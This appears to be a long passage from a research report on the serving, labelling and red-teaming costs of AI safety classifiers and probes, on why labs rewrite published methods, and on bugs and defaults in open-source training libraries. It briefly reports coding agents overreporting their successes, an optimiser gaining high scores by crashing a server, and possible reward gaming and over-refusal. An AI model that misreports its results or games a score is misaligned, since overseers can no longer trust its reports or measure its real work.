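For the later system, Anthropic gives only relative costs, with the final system at 3.5 compared with 100 for the previous generation. If the previous generation cost the same $0.016 per exchange, the final system would still cost the hypothetical service about $56,000 a day, or $20 million a year, even after this 29-fold reduction. This estimate is rough because the two generations used different models.

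Relative figures are also hard to check. Kramár and colleagues report a roughly 50-fold saving for their cascade, which sends 8% of queries to Gemini 2.5 Flash, but an appendix puts the share at about 3% for what appears to be the same setting. If all queries cost the same, 8% would mean a 12.5-fold saving and 3% a 33-fold saving. Reporting the number of calls and tokens would have shown which share was right.

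### Operation counts and serving costs

Absolute figures can also mislead if they count only arithmetic. Iris, a probe that monitors the model Beam, needs about 688,000 operations per token. Beam uses about 23 billion of its parameters for each token, which takes about 46 billion operations, so the probe adds 0.0015% to the arithmetic. On a shared GPU, however, it reduced throughput by 4.8%, about 3,200 times that percentage.

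Alfano and colleagues warn that their operation counts don't measure latency or monetary cost. The counts leave out moving data through memory, communication between chips and some smaller calculations. They also can't include the delay between generating a token and scoring it. The team could quantify the difference only because it had also built the serving integration.

Anthropic calls the marginal cost of a linear probe "effectively zero", based on an operation count for Gemma 3 27B, which is not the model its production probe is used on. The count therefore doesn't establish that the production probe is very cheap to serve, though it may well be.

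Khatri measured Undercurrent's delays, but only on a laptop. The library's documentation specifies a test with Llama 3.1 8B on a data-centre GPU, which Khatri admits to not having run yet. That admission is much more useful to an adopter than an optimistic guess.

### The runs behind the result

A published probe is usually the best of many candidates. Alfano and colleagues searched 648 configurations, 108 for each of six designs, varying the layer, the smoothing, the learning rate and its schedule, and a setting in the loss. They don't report how much compute the search used, and an outsider can't work it out without knowing how they handled the activations.

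Running Beam once over the 2.1 billion training tokens takes about 10²⁰ operations. On a GPU that sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second, that is 27 GPU-hours. Each probe trained for four passes over the data. At $3 per GPU-hour, and assuming every configuration used the full training set, the cost of producing the activations would be:

| Method | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Run Beam once and store the activations | 27 | $81, plus storage |
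| Recompute on each pass, training all 648 probes together | 108 | $324 |
| Recompute on each pass for every probe separately | 70,000 | $210,000 |

Storing the activations for the three layers in the search would take about 65 terabytes. No sensible team would choose the last method, but a group that can train only a few probes at a time would fall between the last two rows.

The other papers disagree about whether to store activations. Anthropic recommends recomputing them during training, because this is faster than moving stored ones, and testing several probes on them at once. Kramár and colleagues recommend storing them on disk. They attribute the difference to their probes reading one layer while Anthropic's read many. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 two-byte numbers per layer for each token, storing the activations from every layer for 2.1 billion tokens would take about 800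 terabytes.

Compute figures can also obscure engineering effort. Kramár and colleagues report that training on long prompts took 22 times as much compute as training on short ones. They also built a custom data pipeline that improved their use of the accelerators about fivefold. If the 22-fold figure already includes that improvement, a team without such a pipeline might need more than 100 times as much compute for long prompts as for short ones.

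The Gemini paper describes what didn't work in unusual detail. Eight alternative prompts for the language-model classifier brought no clear improvement. A multi-step system for generating test attacks did no better than repeating its first step, so the team dropped it. The automated search for probe designs needed several rounds of debugging before the team could trust its scores. These accounts could save another team months, though the paper doesn't report how many GPU-hours or how much working time each effort took.

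The cost that papers most consistently leave out is labelling. Iris's training set has just over a million chunks, each labelled using several language-model calls, but the paper doesn't give the total number of calls or their price. If each chunk took five calls and each call read 20,000 tokens, labelling the set would take about 100 billion tokens. At $0.10 to $1 per million tokens, that would cost $10,000 to $100,000.

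### Performance against tuning budget

There is an established way to report tuning. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting the best score that a team should expect after a given number of trials, instead of only the best score the authors found. To do this, the authors of a paper sort the validation scores from all *N* of their trials from lowest (*v*₁) to highest (*v*_N). The expected best score after *n* trials is then

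Σᵢ *v*ᵢ × [(*i*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*i* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ]

The expression in brackets is the probability that *v*ᵢ is the best of *n* random draws from the list, where the same score can come up more than once.

Suppose researchers train two kinds of probe with five settings each. Probe A detects 60%, 62%, 64%, 66% and 90% of attacks, and probe B detects 74%, 75%, 76%, 77% and 78%. A paper that reported only each probe's best result would give 90% for A and 78% for B.

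| Trials the adopter can afford | Expected best, probe A | Expected best, probe B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.4% | 76.0% |
| 2 | 73.5% | 76.8% |
| 3 | 77.1% | 77.2% |
| 4 | 79.9% | 77.4% |
| 5 | 82.0% | 77.6% |

A team that can run only one or two trials should choose probe B, although probe A has a much better headline result. The curve for A is uncertain because it depends heavily on one good result out of five. It also applies only if the adopter searches the same range of settings at random. If the paper reports the setting that reached 90%, the adopter can start there, though it may not be the best setting for a different model.

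The method takes almost no extra work, because the researchers already have the scores. Kramár and colleagues made a similar calculation when they compared designs, but only for a budget of 100 seeds. A team that can train only five seeds would need the calculation for that smaller budget.

### Staff and red-teaming

None of the five papers reports how long its authors spent on engineering, but the credits give some indication. Constitutional Classifiers++ has 29 authors. Anthropic credits 14 of them with building infrastructure for the probes and classifiers, and six with developing the methods. Two are credited with both. The first Constitutional Classifiers paper has 43 authors, three of whom implemented the streaming output classifier with support from two more.

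The Gemini paper's author list leaves out most of the people involved in the project. The paper has seven authors, and its acknowledgements name 15 other people who worked on adding probes to the production system.

Credits are a poor measure of time. The total for Anthropic's 14 infrastructure contributors would be about half a person-year if each spent two weeks on the project, and seven person-years if each spent six months. Code size is no better a measure, but it indicates where some of the work went. Khatri wrote about 10,800 lines of code for the Undercurrent library and 13,600 lines of tests.

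Red-teaming, in which people try to defeat a safeguard, is better documented. For the first Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom about 183 were active. It estimated their hours by counting the intervals in which usage logs showed each person was active, then adjusted the result using a paid survey of participants. The estimate was 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). The headline figure of "over 3,000 hours" is therefore conservative, although self-reported hours may have inflated the estimate.

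Anthropic paid out $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour. That rate is a poor basis for a budget, because most of the money depended on successful attacks. The total also excludes the cost of the staff who ran the programme and reviewed 113 reports.

Testing the final version of Constitutional Classifiers++ took an estimated 1,736 hours, roughly a year's work for one person, and about 198,000 attempts. That is an average of one attempt every 32 seconds, which suggests that testers automated some of the work. They made about 1.7 million attempts across the four systems in that paper.

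Even this much testing may not be enough. No participant in the bounty programme found an attack that got past the two-stage cascade on every target question and drew answers nearly as detailed as an unguarded model's. But according to a footnote, experts outside the programme did find universal attacks on it, using substantial effort and automated tools. The cost also recurs, because Anthropic advises repeating human red-teaming periodically and warns that a system tuned only on automated tests can overfit to them.

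### How common the omissions are

Dodge and colleagues also checked a sample of papers from a 2018 language-processing conference. Most gave their final settings, but few gave the number of settings tried. Similarly, a review mentioned in an earlier section found that most major papers on human feedback gave no agreement statistics in their methods sections.

Conferences now use checklists to encourage authors to disclose compute costs. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asks for the hardware and running time of each experiment. It also asks whether the whole project used more compute than the reported experiments, for example on failed runs. Authors can decline to provide this information and explain why, so the checklist doesn't guarantee disclosure.

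The checklist is also designed for people who want to reproduce an experiment rather than run a service. It has questions about compute and crowdworker pay, but none about serving delay, false alarms on live traffic, integration work or upkeep. A paper can therefore satisfy the checklist and still leave most of the audit table empty.

### Why authors leave costs out

Page limits are a weak explanation for these omissions. The Gemini paper's long appendices include the mathematics of choosing thresholds and pseudocode for a probe, so they had room for a table of GPU-hours.

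Confidentiality is a more convincing explanation for companies. Anthropic says it left out some details to protect the system's security. Absolute costs could also reveal an unreleased model's size or a product's profit, while a ratio reveals much less. This would explain why Anthropic describes one classifier only as an internal model about a third the size and cost of another. Confidentiality is a weaker reason for leaving out delay, since competitors can already time the product's responses.

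Papers probably also leave out costs because reviewers reward new ideas, and carefully measuring serving delay seldom involves one. Some costs may be missing because nobody recorded them. Few research teams keep timesheets, and maintenance has barely begun when a paper comes out. Academic groups also usually have no production system or live traffic to measure.

Some researchers would reply that a paper doesn't need to estimate deployment costs. The first paper to show that a probe can detect a kind of misuse is valuable even if the probe is too slow to use. Costs also vary between companies and change quickly. In Anthropic's cascade, an updated second-stage classifier alone reduced compute threefold, so a cost estimate published a year earlier would have been badly out of date.

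The reply is fair for exploratory research. It is much less persuasive when authors present a method as practical, and three of the five papers have "production-grade" or "production-ready" in their titles. Authors can also easily avoid the problem of changing prices by publishing quantities such as tokens, GPU-hours and calls. Readers can then apply their own prices, as they can with the appendix to the first Constitutional Classifiers paper.

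### What a small group could measure

An academic group could measure several of these costs without a production system. To measure latency, it could serve an open 8-billion-parameter model on one rented GPU, with and without the safeguard, at the seven load levels Alfano and colleagues used, from 1 to 64 simultaneous users. Two 20-minute runs of each combination would take a little over nine hours and cost about $28 at $3 per GPU-hour. The group should report throughput, the time to the first token and how long the slowest few per cent of responses take, since an average can hide long waits.

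Public conversation logs such as WildChat can substitute for live traffic. Running the same model over 200,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each would take about three hours on a GPU that sustains 300 trillion operations a second. The measured rate would still differ from the rate on any particular service, but it would be much more informative than a test on a few hundred harmless questions.

The cluster's records usually show the total GPU-hours, including failed runs. A research group could publish that total with the score of every configuration it tried, the number of labels, and the time or tokens each label took. To report roughly how many person-weeks went into developing the method and how many into making it run, the group would only need to keep a note during the project.

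Upkeep is harder to measure before launch, but a group can get a first estimate by moving the safeguard to the next version of the open model. The group would record how much recall and false alarms change at the old threshold, then how many labels, GPU-hours and working days it takes to return both to their earlier levels.

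## Why laboratories rewrite published methods

Laboratories that adopt a published method often write their own code for it. Google DeepMind built its own versions of several probes from other groups' papers, including Anthropic's, and Reflection AI did the same for the designs it compared with Iris. Neither lab explains why at length, so the evidence comes mostly from remarks in their appendices and from studies of research code.

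### Code written for one experiment

The simplest reason to rewrite a method is that no working code exists. Estimates of how many machine-learning papers release code vary widely. *Paper2Code* (2025) found code for 19.5% of papers at three large conferences in 2024, and *Position* (2026), a paper on reproducibility, found it for about 50%. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found it for 77% of 687 papers from a 2025 conference. Much of the gap comes from how code was counted, since *Paper2Code* looked only for links in abstracts, while *RECLAIM* also searched the full text and supplements.

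Released code often doesn't run. *System Log Parsing with Large Language Models* (2025) cites Olszewski and colleagues' study of 750 machine-learning papers from leading security conferences. About 59% provided no code or data, and more than half of the nearly 300 sets of materials the team reviewed could not run at all. So at most about one paper in five came with materials another team could use.

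Code from safety research also often needs changes before it will run. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied 31 benchmarks for jailbreaks, hallucination and prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads). Two researchers separately spent up to four hours trying to run each benchmark, and the team kept the better result. Only 39% ran without changes. That figure appears to include four benchmarks with no public code, and would be 44% without them.

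Researchers often failed to specify which version of a library their code needed. When OpenAI released version 1.0 of its Python library, programs written for the old version stopped working, and each user had to find a fix. Chu and colleagues warn that different fixes can produce different scores, so results from two papers that used the same benchmark may not be comparable.

The structure of a method's code is a better reason to rewrite it than a missing version number, which an engineer can usually fix in an afternoon. *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2025) found that about 80% of conference repositories didn't package their code, which makes it harder to install as part of a larger program. A script that processes one prompt at a time also needs new code before it can run inside an inference engine.

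### Hardware and scale

Code that worked for its authors can break on different hardware. Salunkhe and colleagues gave AI agents published papers to reproduce on Nvidia GH200 machines, which have Arm processors. Several software packages had no ready-made version for those processors. For one paper, an agent solved the problem by rebuilding a package from source. For another paper, the same agent replaced the package with its own version but never validated it, and the grader rejected the result.

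Google's setup differs even more from a typical academic one. Kramár and colleagues computed Gemini's activations on Google's TPUs and saved them to disk. They then trained the probes on a small TPU machine and evaluated them on ordinary processors. The long test prompts didn't fit on one TPU machine, so many workers each loaded a random share of them. The probe takes only a few lines of code, and most of the rest of the code would be little use outside Google.

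Even two large laboratories can need different code for the same job. A rough calculation shows why DeepMind's advice to store activations and Anthropic's advice to recompute them each make sense for their own probes. Suppose a model has 27 billion parameters and 46 layers, each layer produces 4,096 two-byte numbers per token, and the disk delivers 2 gigabytes a second. Recomputing the activations takes about 54 billion operations per token, on a GPU that sustains 300 trillion a second.

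| Source of activations | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| Disk, one layer | 244,000 |
| Disk, all 46 layers | 5,300 |
| Recomputed by the model | 5,600 |

DeepMind's probes read one layer, so storage would be about 44 times as fast. Anthropic's read every layer, so storage would be no faster and would take 46 times as much space. A team that copied either laboratory's data-loading code for the other kind of probe would slow its work or waste disk space.

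### Licences and security

Copyright law can force a rewrite even when the code is good. Without a licence, a company generally can't legally copy the code into a product. It can still write its own version from the paper, because copyright doesn't protect the underlying method. *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (2026) examined 380 repositories and found licensing information in only 35.3% of them. These repositories came from clinical research, so the share may be different in AI safety.

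Security is also a plausible reason, though there is less evidence for it. A safeguard runs close to the model's weights and users' conversations, so a company should know exactly what software it installs. Only 21.6% of the same repositories specified versions for the packages they needed, which means a later installation could bring in unreviewed code. But no laboratory appears to have published a case in which a security review led to a rewrite.

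### Artefacts that fit only one model

A trained probe or steering vector is almost useless on an unrelated model. Its length may not match that of the model's activations, which have 5,120 numbers in Reflection AI's Beam and 4,096 in the example above. Even if the lengths match, the numbers mean different things in the two models. Engineers could reorder the entries of a model's activations, reorder its weights to match, and get exactly the same answers, but a probe trained on the old order would apply its weights to the wrong entries. Two models trained separately have no shared order.

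The experiments in Anthropic's paper used a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, but the company's production system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 and needed a probe for that model's activations.

Designs and training text transfer between models much better than a probe's weights do. DeepMind's automated search found a probe design for Gemini that was also among the best on the open model Gemma 2 9B after retraining. Alfano and colleagues trained Iris partly on conversations that other models had written, running the text through Beam to get the activations. An outside group that wants others to use its probe should therefore release the labelled text as well as the weights, although text about weapons or cyberattacks may be too dangerous to publish.

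### A rewrite that lost 13 points

Rewriting can make a method worse. Kramár and colleagues at DeepMind tested their probe designs on the public datasets and model, Gemma 2 9B, that Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues had used in an earlier study. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The earlier study's logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe, had a median AUROC of 0.944, while DeepMind's linear probe reached 0.814.

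The loss was concentrated in certain datasets:

| Dataset | Earlier logistic regression | DeepMind's linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Short descriptions | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Technology news | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Political news | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Entertainment news | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Deontology | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Justice | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Truthfulness | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Commonsense morality | 0.83 | 0.77 |

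The earlier method's median is 0.951 in this table and 0.944 in the text, but the gap is large either way.

Kramár and colleagues blame their training infrastructure, because they had tuned the learning rate, batch size and regularisation (the penalty on large weights) for probes with at least 10 or 100 times as many parameters. This is plausible. Logistic regression with the usual penalty has a single best solution, so any program should find it if it trains for long enough on the same inputs with the same penalty. DeepMind's general settings were 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001. Its optimiser typically changes each weight by no more than about the learning rate per step, so a weight could move by only about 0.1 in total, which may have been too little for a linear probe.

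The inputs may also have contributed. DeepMind's linear probe averages over all tokens, which should work for news topics, because they affect the wording throughout, but less well for ethical judgements, which can depend on a few words. Kramár and colleagues don't report retuning the linear probe, so the cause remains uncertain.

The paper also advises choosing a design before trying many random seeds. That advice still holds, but the weak baseline makes the evidence for it look stronger than it is. On these datasets, the best design beat the linear probe by 0.109, about ten times the average gain from choosing the best seed (0.011). The best designs beat the earlier logistic regression by only about 0.031, or three times the gain from seeds. The linear probe's 6.4% error in the cyberattack tests probably came from the same training code, so a linear probe may be able to do better there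 too.

Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda worked on both the DeepMind paper and the earlier study, so knowing the original work well didn't prevent the loss. The team could recognise the problem because it had a published result for the same model to compare with, but a laboratory that rewrites a method for a private model usually has no published result to check against.

### Comparing designs without copying systems

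Some rewrites are made to compare designs under the same conditions. Alfano and colleagues describe their baselines as examining "related architectures rather than reproducing the cited systems". They trained every design on the same chunk labels and the same model, so differences in the results are more likely to come from the designs. A faithful copy of Anthropic's probe would have required Claude's activations and Anthropic's training data, and Reflection AI has neither. The comparison can help a team choose a design, but it doesn't show that Iris is better than the probes that guard Claude or Gemini.

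Reflection AI used outside work where it fitted. It built its serving code on vLLM and SGLang, used public test sets, and bought attack data from other companies. In its version of Anthropic's weighted loss, training treats the token weights as fixed at each step, so the probe can't reduce its loss just by shifting weight away from tokens it has misjudged. Most of the parts that Reflection AI wrote or changed depended on its own model, labels and policy.

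### Understanding what the team maintains

Engineers may also rewrite a safeguard to understand it well enough to repair it. Anthropic found bugs in its serving code that let attackers past its classifiers, and it recommends testing the complete system across different implementations and deployment environments. Engineers will probably find such bugs faster in code they wrote than in code they copied.

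Published code can also differ from its paper. For seven of the 100 papers in RECLAIM, a released configuration file or model description gave a different setting from the paper. An engineer who only runs the code may miss the conflict, but rebuilding the method forces them to notice it and choose a setting.

However, this reason is much weaker if the engineers don't write the new code themselves. In an October 2026 filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). Engineers can study Claude's code, but they could also study the original authors' code.

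### What cheaper code changes

According to the same filing, Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* gives eight times for the second quarter and notes that the real gain in productivity is unclear. Even if the two figures measure slightly different things, such a jump in one quarter suggests that the amount of code is a poor measure of useful work. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimates Claude led only 26% of the company's AI research and development.

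Writing the code is only part of a rewrite. Suppose a team needs four weeks to write the code, two to work out details missing from the paper, and four to collect data and validate the result. If AI makes writing the code ten times as fast, the total falls from 10 weeks to 6.4. AI can help with the other six weeks too, but it can recover an unpublished setting only by trying alternatives.

PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark, measures how well agents can rebuild 20 machine-learning papers without their original code. Its detailed rubric gives partial credit. In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (April 2026), the best system averaged 33.7 out of 100. LLM Stats' *PaperBench* page lists 63.5% for the model Kimi K2.5 but doesn't specify the version of the test, so the two scores may not be comparable.

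RECLAIM is more useful for deciding whether to rewrite a method, because it compares papers with and without released code. Salunkhe and colleagues asked four agents to reproduce one main result from each of the same 100 papers.

| What the authors released | Papers | Reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data | 33 | 27% |
| No code | 33 | 15% |

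The team left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of cost, so these rates probably understate what a leading laboratory's agents can do. The drop from 41% to 15% matters more here. The papers without code may have been harder in other ways, but the missing code very likely made some difference.

Failed attempts used an average of 29% of their computing allowance, so computing power wasn't the main obstacle. The most common mistake, in 63 of 400 runs, was to write the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. The agents also overreported their successes. They claimed 128, but the grader, another language model with access to the logs, confirmed 73. One agent, MiniMax-M2.7, claimed 43 when only 10 of its runs had succeeded.

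A larger but less controlled effort produced similar evidence. In *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, Abid describes a 19-day event in 2026 at which 1,221 people used coding agents to check 2,226 conference papers. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, but only 266 (12%) were fully reproduced. For 242 papers, independent teams reached conflicting results. An attempt in RECLAIM cost about $12, so a laboratory can easily afford several, but someone still has to work out which result is right when they conflict.

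Optimising code automatically brings a similar risk. When Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to improve their test attacks, it sometimes earned a high score by crashing the server, because the scoring program counted a missing response as a success. They fixed the scoring and found that such surprises were common.

### The case for starting with the original

Some rewriting is probably habit. Engineers tend to prefer code in their own style, and replacing someone else's work can be more satisfying than repairing it. No study appears to have measured how much effort this wastes, but RECLAIM gives some support to the view that some rewriting is unnecessary. The agent ran the paper's own main program in 58 of the 73 successful runs (79%), but in only 160 of the 299 failed runs (54%). Part of that difference must come from papers that had no code to run.

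AI also makes existing code easier to adapt, so it doesn't clearly favour rewriting. An agent can add missing version numbers, replace an outdated library call or move a script to another chip. If agents do better with the original code than without it, easier programming may be a reason to keep more of that code.

The best reason to rewrite a method independently is that it tests the paper. The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* argues that if nobody can reproduce a result without the authors' code, the paper may have left out something essential. The original code may also contain a bug that improves the results. Salunkhe and colleagues cite an effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers without the authors' code, so failed rewrites are common enough that their causes are worth investigating. For a safeguard, finding out that a result depends on a bug is well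 worth a few weeks of work.

But a team learns this only if it compares its version with the original. Outside researchers' code is therefore most useful as a reference, even if none of it reaches production. Engineers can run it on a small open model, save its intermediate values and final scores, and require their own version to match them before moving to the production model. Similarly, in the successful RECLAIM runs that had to rebuild a method, the rebuilt part was checked against a figure in the paper before much computing time was used.

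For a linear probe, the comparison takes minutes. The team runs both programs on the same stored activations and labels, with the same penalty, and checks that the scores agree. If DeepMind's training code and the earlier logistic regression had still differed by 13 points in this test, the engineers could have ruled out the inputs and looked at the training settings.

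## How open-source training libraries carry methods into use

Academic groups and smaller companies usually use a post-training library instead of writing their own training software. The library contains working versions of the main methods and the code needed to run them. Once it includes a method, users can try that method by changing a line or two of configuration, but they also get any mistakes in the library's version.

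### What a library contains

The method is mostly a formula for the loss. The library supplies the code that puts each conversation into the model's format, splits it into tokens, pads short examples and marks which tokens count towards the loss. For reinforcement learning, it must also connect the trainer to an inference engine and send the engine new weights during training.

Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation shows how to train a model with more than 70 billion parameters on five machines with eight GPUs each. Four machines train the model, and the fifth runs vLLM to generate responses.

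A library also sets defaults, and these matter because many users never change them.

| Library | Main backer | Use |
|---|---|---|
| TRL | Hugging Face | More than 75 methods, from a single GPU to several machines |
| verl | ByteDance | Reinforcement learning on very large models, tested at 671 billion parameters |
| OpenRLHF | No company | Reinforcement learning and DPO on clusters |
| NeMo RL | Nvidia | Reinforcement learning, including for Nvidia's own 550-billion-parameter model |
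| Open Instruct | Allen Institute for AI | Reinforcement learning with a choice of algorithms |

The descriptions of the first three come mainly from Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0*, a March 2026 announcement that compares TRL with eight alternatives. Hugging Face describes TRL as a general-purpose library that is easy to set up, and concedes that others are built for higher throughput. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model in verl and TRL. On one task, verl processed 4,600 tokens a second per GPU and TRL processed 1,854.

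### Direct preference optimisation

Researchers at Stanford published DPO in May 2023, and Hugging Face's TRL library had a trainer for it by August. Kashif Rasul contributed the trainer and Quentin Gallouédec later refactored it, according to the library's *dpo trainer* page. An early version of the *DPO Trainer* documentation lists two losses, the one from the paper and a "hinge" alternative. According to the same documentation, the trainer creates a reference model if the user doesn't supply one.

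TRL has since added more losses, which users select with a single setting. That choice can change the effect of other settings. According to an older edition of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the original loss sums the log-probabilities of a response's tokens, while a variant called IPO averages them. For a 300-token response, the sum is 300 times the average, so a β tuned for one loss is a poor guide to choosing β for the other.

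The same documentation describes a setting, zero by default, for the probability that a preference label is wrong. By the earlier estimate, about 16% of OpenAI's labels were wrong, so a team using human data should probably test a higher value.

Other libraries then copied TRL's version. The DPO loss in PyTorch's torchtune library is based on TRL's, according to torchtune's documentation, which links to the exact line of code. Cerebras, which makes AI chips, has a similar note in its source code. Copying saves work, but a later correction in TRL doesn't automatically reach the copies.

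Hugging Face's researchers used TRL's trainer for Zephyr, a small open chat model, in autumn 2023. Meta used DPO for Llama 3, so the method reached a large developer, but this doesn't show that Meta used TRL's code. *Escaping the Verifier*, a 2025 research paper, ran its DPO baselines in TRL and its reinforcement learning in verl.

### Group relative policy optimisation

GRPO spread more slowly at first. Pan (2026), in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, traced methods through the code histories of seven open-source libraries, including all those in the table except Open Instruct. The GRPO paper appeared on 5 February 2024, and the first of the seven libraries added the method 350 days later, on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek released R1 that month. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that R1's sister model, R1-Zero, learned to reason through GRPO without any supervised fine-tuning. The timing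 suggests that a famous model did more to spread GRPO than the original paper had. All seven libraries now include the method.

Gallouédec also contributed TRL's GRPO trainer. Its defaults differ considerably from the DeepSeek-R1 settings that Hugging Face's *Paper Index* recommends for reproducing the method:

| Setting | TRL default | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on drift from the starting model (β) | 0 | 0.001 |
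| Clip ratio (ε) | 0.2 | 10 |
| Responses per question | 8 | 16 |
| Maximum response length | 256 tokens | 32,768 tokens |
| Averaging of the loss | Over all tokens together | Within each response first |

TRL by default sets β, the weight of the penalty for drifting from a reference model, to zero. The trainer then doesn't need to load the reference model, which saves memory. The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which a learned reward model is accurate. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this is unnecessary for mathematics when a program checks the answers. But safety training often uses a learned reward model, so a team that accepts TRL's default loses a protection against reward gaming.

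The documentation is also unclear about how TRL corrects for differences between vLLM and the trainer by default. It describes truncated importance sampling, which caps the correction, as active by default. But the list of settings gives the default mode as a "mask" applied to whole sequences, which, according to the same page, discards outliers instead of capping them. A researcher who reported using "TRL's defaults" might not know which correction the run had used.

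### A length bias in the averaging

The last row of the table above reflects an error that several libraries shared. For *G* responses to one question, with |*o*ᵢ| tokens in response *i* and a loss ℓᵢₜ for each token, the original GRPO loss is

(1 / *G*) Σᵢ (1 / |*o*ᵢ|) Σₜ ℓᵢₜ

Liu and colleagues proposed dividing by a constant *L*, such as the maximum response length, instead of by each response's own length:

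(1 / (*G* × *L*)) Σᵢ Σₜ ℓᵢₜ

Suppose a model gives four responses to a question. Two have 100 tokens, one right and one wrong, and two have 1,000 tokens, again one right and one wrong. With *L* at 1,000, each token's share of the loss is:

| Averaging | Token in a 100-token response | Token in a 1,000-token response |
|---|---|---|
| Original GRPO | 1/400 | 1/4,000 |
| Constant *L* (Dr. GRPO) | 1/4,000 | 1/4,000 |
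| All tokens together (TRL's default) | 1/2,200 | 1/2,200 |

The original formula penalizes each token of the long wrong response only a tenth as much as each token of the short wrong one, so training favors longer responses when the model is wrong. Among correct responses, it reinforces each token of the short one more strongly.

Averaging over all tokens gives every token in the four responses the same weight, but it doesn't completely remove the bias. If the two long responses grew to 10,000 tokens each, every token's weight would drop from 1/2,200 to 1/20,200, so tokens in longer groups would still get less weight.

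In tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the constant stopped responses from growing longer after the reward had levelled off, and wrong answers became much shorter. The researchers also removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. That division gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. For example, a question that one response in eight gets right has 66% of the weight of one that half the responses get right, compared with 44% without the division. TRL still divides by the standard deviation by default.

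The PPO code in TRL, OpenRLHF and verl already had the same length bias, although the PPO formula doesn't contain it. Liu and colleagues suspect that it came from pretraining code, where every sequence has the same length and dividing by it is harmless. This division may have caused part of the growth in response length that many groups had interpreted as a sign that models were learning to reason.

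Nobody appears to have measured the effect on safety training. Refusals are usually shorter than harmful answers, so the original formula would reinforce each token of a refusal more strongly than it would discourage each token of a harmful answer. That could encourage stock refusals, which, as noted earlier, have been linked to refusing too much.

A library can include a fix for an error without applying it by default. TRL changed its default averaging in August 2025, but according to verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* page, verl users have to change three settings to get Dr. GRPO.

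### Two bugs that weakened a baseline

Comparing libraries can reveal errors that go unnoticed when each is used alone. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) ran the same supervised fine-tuning in OpenRLHF and verl, got different scores, and traced the gap to two bugs.

The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a lower-level library that TRL, OpenRLHF and others depend on. To save memory, training often splits a batch into micro-batches and adds up their gradients, the directions in which to change the weights. When users kept the optimiser in the computer's main memory, DeepSpeed passed on only the gradients from the first micro-batch. With eight micro-batches, seven-eighths of the work had no effect. Training still appeared to work, and the bug remained for about a year and a half.

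The other bug was in OpenRLHF, which averaged the average losses of its mini-batches. If one mini-batch has 100 response tokens with an average loss of 2 and another has 900 with an average loss of 1, the average over all tokens is 1.1, but the average of the two averages is 1.5.

| Version | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 |
| Averaging corrected | 49.1 |
| Optimiser corrected | 53.4 |
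| Both corrected | 54.0 |
| verl | 53.8 |

Several papers had compared new methods with a baseline weakened by these bugs. The new methods ran in verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed, so the bugs affected only the baseline. After Limozin and colleagues corrected the baseline, ordinary fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning beat the best published alternative by 3.8 points on one model and 22.2 on another.

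Poor settings hurt the baseline as much as the bugs did. One of those papers used a learning rate ten times lower and a batch twice as large for its baseline. Those settings also gave a score of 48.3 in verl, without either bug. A safety team that tests a new method against a library's standard trainer should therefore tune the baseline properly and check it in a second library.

Users are unlikely to find such bugs for the maintainers. Pan found that only 48 of 7,075 discussion threads in the seven libraries reported a training failure, and 23 of those named no cause. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about failed training runs on one or a few GPUs, describes a run that would have been hard to report. Its reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, so someone watching only the reward would have seen no problem.

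### Which methods get in

Few new methods reach a library. Pan looked at 1,598 papers from January 2025 to June 2026 that proposed a general reinforcement learning method, and found that 37 of the methods (2.3%) had reached at least one of the seven libraries. Those 37 typically took about a month to get there.

About 44% of both the included and the excluded papers that Pan compared had released training code, so releasing code made no visible difference to inclusion. The included papers more often reported tests on models with at least 30 billion parameters (41% against 10%), and their methods more often changed only a coefficient, limit, mask or weight in the existing loss (29% against 9%). These are associations, and large companies may have both more GPUs and better contacts. Still, a small change to a loss is easier to add than a new training stage.

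Maintainers rarely reject methods in public, because hardly anyone proposes them. About 95% of the excluded methods had no thread in any of the libraries. When someone did submit code, it often got no reply, and 17 of 28 such submissions were still open after a median of 196 days.

Methods can also reach users by routes other than the seven libraries. Pan reports that no maintainer had answered a submission to the library slime for a method named FIPO, but Swift's *Loss Types* page offers a ready-made loss with the same name.

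### Safety methods in the libraries

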